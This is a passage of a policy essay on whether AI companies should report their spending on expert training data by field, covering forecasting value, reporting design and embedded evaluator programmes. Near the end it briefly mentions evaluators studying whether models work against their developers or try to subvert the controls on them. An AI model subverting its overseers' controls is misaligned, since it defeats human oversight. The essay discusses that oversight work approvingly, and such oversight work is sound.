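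These percentages are shares of comparisons, so if a coding comparison cost ten times as much as any other, coding's 7 per cent would account for about 43 per cent of the spending. The categories are also too broad to separate lawyers from accountants, and Meta published the figures before most of the growth in specialist work. But the figures show what Meta was asking people to judge, which no rule required it to reveal.

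### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford and other universities, rated 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
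| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |

Three of the indicators deal directly with human-made data: where new data came from, what instructions its makers received, and how the company treats those workers. Another covers the mix of subjects across all the training data. A company could satisfy that indicator by reporting each subject's share of tokens, but a very expensive set of legal tasks would barely change those shares.

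The overall scores are a poor guide to openness about expert data, because a company can gain points for publishing its usage policy or naming its computing provider while keeping its data orders secret. The top three companies in 2025 also probably buy much less expert data than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The first edition, in 2023, had seven indicators on data labour, including wages and outside partners, and the ten companies it covered earned only 17 per cent of the available points on these. They did equally badly on computing, so secrecy about human labour was part of a wider reluctance to reveal what goes into a model.

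### The sources compared

A regulator with access to the private documentation Europe requires can learn more than the public, but developers don't have to include a budget by field.

| Source | What it reveals about expert data | What it omits or need not include | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share-sale filing | Total operating costs, which limit what data could have cost | Spending by field; the summaries mention no data line | Anyone |
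| EU public summary | Whether the developer used private third-party data, with a general description | Price, field and usually vendor | Anyone |
| EU documentation form | How the developer obtained and annotated its data | Price and a breakdown by profession | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| California's AB 2013 | Whether the developer bought or licensed data, and a range for its size | Price and shares by field | Anyone |
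| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing directly | Data purchases of every kind | The public for plans and risk summaries; state officials for incident reports |
| Reports on leading closed models | That paid people contributed | Amount, field and vendor | Anyone |
| Meta's report on Llama 3 | Shares of human comparisons in four broad categories | Price and professional field | Anyone |
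| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Which companies disclose their sources, instructions and treatment of workers | Anything the companies keep secret | Anyone |

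## Would knowing what AI companies buy help forecasting and oversight?

An AI company has to order tasks before it can train a model on them, and train the model before releasing it. Suppose it signs a contract for 5,000 tax tasks in January. The experts finish writing them at the end of March, training runs from April to July, and customers get the model in September. The company and its vendor know in January that the model will be trained on tax work, but everyone else has to wait for the model's scores in September. If the company had to report its orders by field within six weeks of the end of each quarter, outsiders would learn about the tax tasks by mid-May, about four months before the release.

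Advance notice from purchase data is useful only if companies tend to order data in a field before their models become capable in it. Training on a type of professional task does raise models' scores on that type of task, but models also improve at tasks they haven't practised. Development also has to be slow enough for the notice to arrive before the model is released. If a company could go from a signed contract to a released model in ten weeks, the model would come out before the purchase was reported.

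### How far forecasters have missed

Forecasters could use help predicting AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
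| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent until 2030.

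He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as a small step, when it is about as large as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

Data on spending by field might not have corrected either mistake. The worst misses were in mathematics and programming, where outsiders already knew that AI companies were training heavily. Forecasters expected progress in these fields but misjudged how fast it would come. Quarterly spending totals might have helped more, because a company that keeps doubling its orders presumably expects the faster trend to continue. A breakdown by field should help most with forecasting which skills will come first, such as whether models will become good at tax before nursing.

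### What a company would report

The following illustrative design uses Barber and Denain's account of how the market works. It would complement Bansal and Maini's proposal that evaluators declare their income from the companies they rank.

Each quarter, the company would state how much it had committed to spend in each field, counting an order when it signs the contract instead of when it pays. It could define the fields using the 22 job families in the US Department of Labor's database, as Mercor did for its map of benchmarks. Those families combine sensitive subjects with ordinary ones, so the company's report would need separate lines for biology, chemistry and computer security.

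The company would report bands instead of exact sums. A company that commits $1 billion a year commits about $250 million a quarter, or an average of $11 million per job family. Suitable bands might be under $1 million, $1 million to $5 million, $5 million to $25 million, and over $25 million. Here is part of an invented company's report.

| Field | Committed this quarter | Main product | Made by | Intended use |
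|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Over $25 million | Environments | Vendors and own staff | Training |
| Accounting and tax | $5 million to $25 million | Tasks with rubrics | Vendors | Training |
| Law | Under $1 million | Tasks with rubrics | Own staff | Testing |
| Biology | $1 million to $5 million | Example answers | Vendors | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests |

The software line is no surprise. The tax line would be interesting if the company had been in the lowest band the quarter before.

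Only the buyer can fill in the last column. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers use environments for RL and how much they use them to generate example answers. The buyer may also change its mind, since the same task can be used for RL, for supervised fine-tuning or as a test. It would then have to correct its old reports.

The company should also mark exclusive purchases, because exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Otherwise, $20 million spent on exclusive tasks would look like far more practice than $4 million or $5 million spent on the same tasks without exclusivity.

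### How much a purchase should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that within a year a model will prepare company tax returns as accurately as an accountant. She then learns that a leading AI company has placed a large order for tax tasks. How much she should change her forecast depends on how much more often such orders come before a breakthrough than at other times.

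If a large order is three times as likely before a breakthrough as otherwise, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one triples the estimated odds of a breakthrough. A 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, rises to odds of 9 to 7, which is a probability of 9/16, or about 56 per cent.

If every company buys in every field, an order is just as likely whether or not a breakthrough is coming, so her odds are multiplied by one and her forecast stays at 30 per cent. The real market is probably somewhere in between. If large orders came before 90 per cent of breakthroughs but also in 80 per cent of other cases, her forecast would rise only to about 33 per cent. In a popular field like tax, learning that a company bought something therefore barely changes the forecast, but a jump from the lowest band to the highest happens less often and should be more informative.

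The absence of an order is also informative. Suppose large orders precede 60 per cent of breakthroughs and occur in 20 per cent of cases without a breakthrough, which keeps the ratio at three. If the forecaster learns that nobody has placed a large order, she should lower her forecast from 30 to about 18 per cent.

The Brier score can measure how much such knowledge improves forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 30 per cent, and is right about that rate, scores 0.21. One who says 56 per cent after a large order and 18 per cent otherwise scores about 0.18. This 15 per cent improvement is useful but would leave most of the uncertainty in place, and it depends on an assumed ratio of three.

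### Testing the signal on past purchases

AI companies could give a researcher they trust the records of several years of training data orders, to test whether those orders predict which capabilities appear. The researcher would run each company's older and newer models on the same questions in every field. The questions have to be new, and whoever writes them should not have sold the training data.

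She could measure each gain in log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of questions the model gets right. This avoids the mistake Todd made with low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a step of 0.71 on this scale, and a rise from 10 to 20 per cent is a step of 0.81. She would then fit an equation such as

*G* = *a* + *b* + *βS* + *γ* log *C* + error

where *G* is a model's gain in one field in one quarter. The usual gain in that field is *a*, and *b* is what models gained in every field that quarter. *S* is the company's spending band two quarters earlier, numbered from 0 for no spending to 4, and *C* is the computing it used for all its training. If *β* came out at 0.2, a company that moved up two bands could expect an extra gain of 0.4, enough to raise a score from 30 to 39 per cent.

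*C* has to be the company's total computing, not just the part it used in that field. A company that buys 5,000 tax tasks has to use computing to train on them, so holding tax computing constant would leave out some of the tasks' effect.

Leaving out *b* would be a worse mistake. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Mercor's sales also grew quickly over that period, so leaving out *b* would mean crediting the data with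 progress that happened in every field.

Knowing what companies buy helps a forecaster if it adds to what she can predict from public information, whether or not the data causes the gains. If companies buy legal tasks when their models are about to become good at law anyway, she can still use the orders to predict that improvement. But suppose models gain 5 points more in fields with large orders than in other fields, and someone who looked only at recent scores would already have predicted 4 of those points. Disclosing the orders would then help her predict only the remaining point, however large the effect of the data.

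The most direct test would be to ask people or AI systems for forecasts with and without the spending reports. This has become much cheaper because AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A researcher could give the same system several hundred questions about future scores, once with the reports and once without, and compare the Brier scores a year later. She could use old questions only if the system's training had ended before the answers came out. Alexander adds that researchers still have to learn how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as how a model's tax score would change if its developer doubled its data order. A regulator would probably ask many such questions.

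### Job listings, vendor accounts and leaks

Job listings are the best clue outsiders have to what AI companies buy, because they are public, appear within days of an order and specify a profession. A job board that tracks dozens of platforms by field, such as AITraining.jobs, could publish a monthly count of listings for accountants or virologists at almost no cost.

But the listings don't name the buyer, and even the contractors know it only as "the client". If the number of platforms advertising for organic chemists rose from three to twelve, several AI companies might have become interested in chemistry, or one company might have offered the same project to twelve vendors. A vendor may also advertise for chemists before it has an order, to show a customer a list of names. An AI company that uses its own employees appears on these boards only through a few job advertisements of its own.

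Vendors' revenue shows how the whole market is growing, but it can hide a large change at one buyer. Mercor lost Meta's business in the spring of 2026, but Dina reports that by July it was in talks to double its valuation. Someone who followed only Mercor's total sales could have missed Meta's departure. Sales figures also aren't broken down by field.

Leaks can be more specific, but they aren't selected to be representative. The obvious example is the breach at Mercor, which happened after hackers tampered with LiteLLM, open-source software that many firms use. Nolan reported on 2 April in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) that Mercor had confirmed that it was a victim and that the breach might have exposed company and user data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI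 and Anthropic opened investigations, and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people.

Some accounts state more firmly than others that the hackers obtained information about training. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) records the exposure of "AI training information" as a fact, but that summary is AI-generated. The Next Web and Mercor are more cautious about what the hackers may have obtained. Mercor confirmed that there had been a breach, but this did not establish that Meta was buying chemistry data or that Anthropic was buying legal data.

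Another leak, in September 2026, shows that AI companies can also get training material from outside the vendor market. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used internal documents and real prompts to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't have to order these conversations from a vendor, so a forecaster who watched only its purchases would miss them. But a leak about one project can't show how much of OpenAI's training depends on such material, or whether the share is growing.

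Together, these clues might show that the industry is moving into a new profession. They are much less likely to show which company is moving, how much it is spending, or whether it wants training data or a test. But if a trial found that forecasters did as well with job listings as with full spending reports, there would be little reason to demand the reports for forecasting.

### What overseers could do with the information

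Regulators and outside evaluators can't test a model for everything, and a good test of professional work may take months to write. If evaluators knew that a company had ordered ten times as much expert training data in computer security as before, they could start recruiting security specialists while the company was still training the model.

Until recently, evaluators often saw only a model's final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model can do serious harm while its developer is using it internally. A spending report would arrive before any version of the model, but it would not help much with the danger that worries Apollo Research most, a model that works against its developer. No company orders data to teach that behaviour, so it wouldn't appear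 under any field in the report.

Spending reports are better suited to dangers that come from specialist knowledge. A regulator could watch for unusual buying in a few hazardous fields, such as parts of biology and chemistry. If five companies reported on three such fields every quarter, the regulator would receive 60 entries a year. Suppose it asks about any entry that has risen by two spending bands, and ordinary business causes such a rise in 5 per cent of cases. It would then ask about three harmless increases a year. A phone call would settle most of them, since the company might be helping customers who develop medicines or preparing a safety test.

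Small orders could still be dangerous. A thousand tasks at $1,650 each would fall in the second-lowest band, and a model that already has most of the knowledge may need only a modest number of good examples. So a regulator shouldn't skip tests it would otherwise run just because a report shows no large orders.

An evaluator could also use the reports to check its own tests. If the evaluator hires a vendor to write a hundred tax questions, and an AI company has just bought 5,000 tax tasks from the same vendor, a high score may reflect practice on very similar work. A spending report could raise this suspicion, but the evaluator would need to compare its questions with the training tasks to confirm it.

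### Objections

AI companies are likely to object that their orders are trade secrets. Some make data in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and xAI has gone to court over a law that requires far less detail. Reporting in bands would hide the size and price of a single contract but not the company's priorities, which are more valuable. A year's delay would protect those priorities, but the public would then read about January's tax order only after the model's release in September. The objection therefore succeeds against prompt public reports that name companies, but it is much weaker against a report that only a regulator can read.

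Public reports could also help competitors, including foreign developers that file no reports themselves, decide what to buy. A Chinese developer that read about an American rival's move into tax could ask the same vendor for tax tasks. Competitors can already learn a little of this from job listings, but the reports would be more reliable. Publishing only the industry's total for each field would reveal less. Even then, a regulator would have to withhold the total whenever one company accounted for most of it, which would happen often with so few large buyers.

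A company could avoid the reports by replacing bought tasks with synthetic ones. Suppose it stops paying $1.65 million for 1,000 tax tasks and instead has a model write 100,000 of them for a dollar each. Its reported spending falls from the second band to the lowest, even though its model gets a hundred times as many tasks. The company should therefore also report the number of tasks in each field, however they were made, and the share of its RL computing that each field used. Computing covers every kind of task, including those built from users' conversations, but the company can report it only once training is under way, so a regulator would also want reports of orders, which give earlier notice.

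Relabelling is a simpler way to hide an order. A company could record chemistry tasks as "scientific reasoning", or put a $30 million law project under office work because the lawyers were reviewing emails. Tax authorities deal with a similar problem by collecting reports from both the employer and the bank. If vendors also reported which professions they had hired for each customer, the regulator could compare the two sets of figures and ask to see a sample of the tasks where they differed. Vendor reports wouldn't cover work that a company did entirely with its own staff, so the regulator would also need the right to inspect company records.

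Safety work is the hardest case because it can look like an attempt to build a dangerous ability. To teach a model to refuse dangerous biology questions, or to test whether it can answer them, a company has to pay people who understand biology. The column for intended use helps, but a company could describe almost any order as safety work, and the same questions can serve both purposes. A regulator could ask to see the rubrics, which would show whether they reward refusal or a correct answer. Publishing these orders would be harmful, because a company publicly reported to have tripled its spending on biology might respond by buying fewer safety tests. This is a strong reason to keep hazardous fields out of any public report and to respond to a large order with questions rather than a penalty.

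### Who should see the figures?

| Channel | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Any forecaster can use them and check them | They reveal companies' plans, or arrive too late to give notice |
| Confidential filings to a regulator | The regulator can compare every company in the same categories | The public has to trust the regulator, which needs staff who understand the orders |
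| Evaluators working inside the company | They can compare orders with the tasks and the finished model | They depend on terms that the company has agreed to |

The channel inside companies is new. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Spending on data by field fits that description. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

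In its November assessment, METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny's list of the internal data METR reviewed includes benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, but not data orders. If METR did study the orders, the public might learn that they justified new tests in some field, without seeing an amount. That would be enough for an evaluator choosing what to test but would give a forecaster very little to calculate with.

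OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let them see "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it, so an assessor could in principle check whether its test questions resembled OpenAI's training tasks. Their assignments are on other subjects, though. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run.

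OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, describes a six-week visit in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

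Arrangements like these can't replace confidential filings. They cover only the companies that have volunteered, some last only weeks, and two evaluators with different terms may not be able to compare what they saw. But they could begin sooner than a new law, and they would let someone check a filing against the actual tasks. Their terms could also still change. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information such evaluators should see. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support these evaluators, including their access. A quarterly table of data orders would be a small addition to a standard for what evaluators see.

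Evaluators could also ask AI companies what data they buy. Transluce can request more access from OpenAI during its pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If Transluce asked for one quarter's data orders, broken down by field, the public would at least learn whether OpenAI was willing to share them with an evaluator.
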